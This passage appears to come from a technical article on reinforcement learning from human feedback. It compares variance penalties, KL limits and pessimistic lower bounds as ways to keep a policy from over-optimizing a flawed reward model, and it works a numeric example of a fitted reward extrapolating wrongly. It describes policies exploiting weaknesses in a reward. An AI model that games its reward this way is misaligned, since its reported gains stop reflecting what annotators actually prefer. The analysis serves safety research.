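| Pythia-1.4B, loose | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tight | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, loose | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The penalty barely changed the risk, while dividing by the variance reduced it greatly for Qwen. The result supports using uncertainty in training, though not in the form of this penalty. But the risk measures only how often the policy fails to improve, not the size of the average improvement. The method also estimates a single variance per response and ignores correlations between responses. An error common to every response to a prompt therefore increases s², even though it doesn't affect which response is best.

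The form of the limit also affects the risk. PPO usually limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the original ones. In a simulation where the original policy strongly favored a few of 100 responses, the risk was 41% with the ordinary KL limit, 37% with a KL limit weighted by variance, and 19% with a simpler limit that ignored both variance and the original probabilities.

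Theoretical work by Wu and colleagues gives another reason why a penalty may add little. With a KL term in the training objective and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor between e^(−η) and e^η, where η is the strength of optimization. At η = 1, no response can become more than about 2.7 times as likely, so training cannot concentrate on a rare response just because the model overestimates its reward. If the comparisons cover the original policy's responses, training on the fitted reward without a penalty needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the best value of the objective, the same rate that earlier work established for pessimistic methods.

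The constant in this guarantee grows quickly with η. Going from η = 1 to η = 5 raises the required number of comparisons about 15,000-fold, so the guarantee is of little use for strong optimization. In the paper's experiments, plain training did slightly worse than methods that add uncertainty to the reward while collecting new data. The experiments don't compare plain training with pessimism.

Older results were more favorable to penalties. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles helped reduce the damage from optimizing a flawed reward, and λ = 0.1 was their best setting. Banerjee and colleagues found almost no benefit with the same setting, so the gain does not seem to carry over reliably to other models and measures of success.

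### Optimization beyond the data

Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of RLHF that a policy can move far from the original model and exploit weaknesses in the reward. A lower bound helps if the weakness comes from an imprecisely estimated weight, because the standard error is then large, but not if the preference model is wrong in a direction where the weight is precisely estimated.

In the earlier example where no single weight fitted both groups, the compared responses differed by one or three sources, and the fitted weight was 0.549 with a sandwich standard error of 0.089. Between a response with 20 sources and one with three, the fitted reward difference is 9.3 with a standard error of 1.5, so the lower end of the 95% interval is 6.4. But if annotators stop caring about additional sources after the third, the true difference is zero.

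The standard error grows with distance from the data, but the fitted difference grows in proportion. Each additional source raises the lower bound by 0.549 − 1.96 × 0.089 = 0.37, so a pessimistic search always adds more sources. With 100 times as many comparisons of the same kind, each source would raise the bound by 0.53, which would strengthen this error.

A larger multiplier can slow such a search, and a KL term can keep the policy closer to responses that annotators have seen, but neither measures the error. Measuring it requires annotators to compare the selected responses with responses from the original model. Suppose the reward model predicts that annotators will choose the selected response 90% of the time, but in 400 new independent comparisons they choose it 180 times, or 45%, with an interval of 40% to 50%. The prediction is then too high by at least 40 percentage points. This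 result applies only to the policy that produced those responses, and further training can produce new responses that the reward model overestimates.
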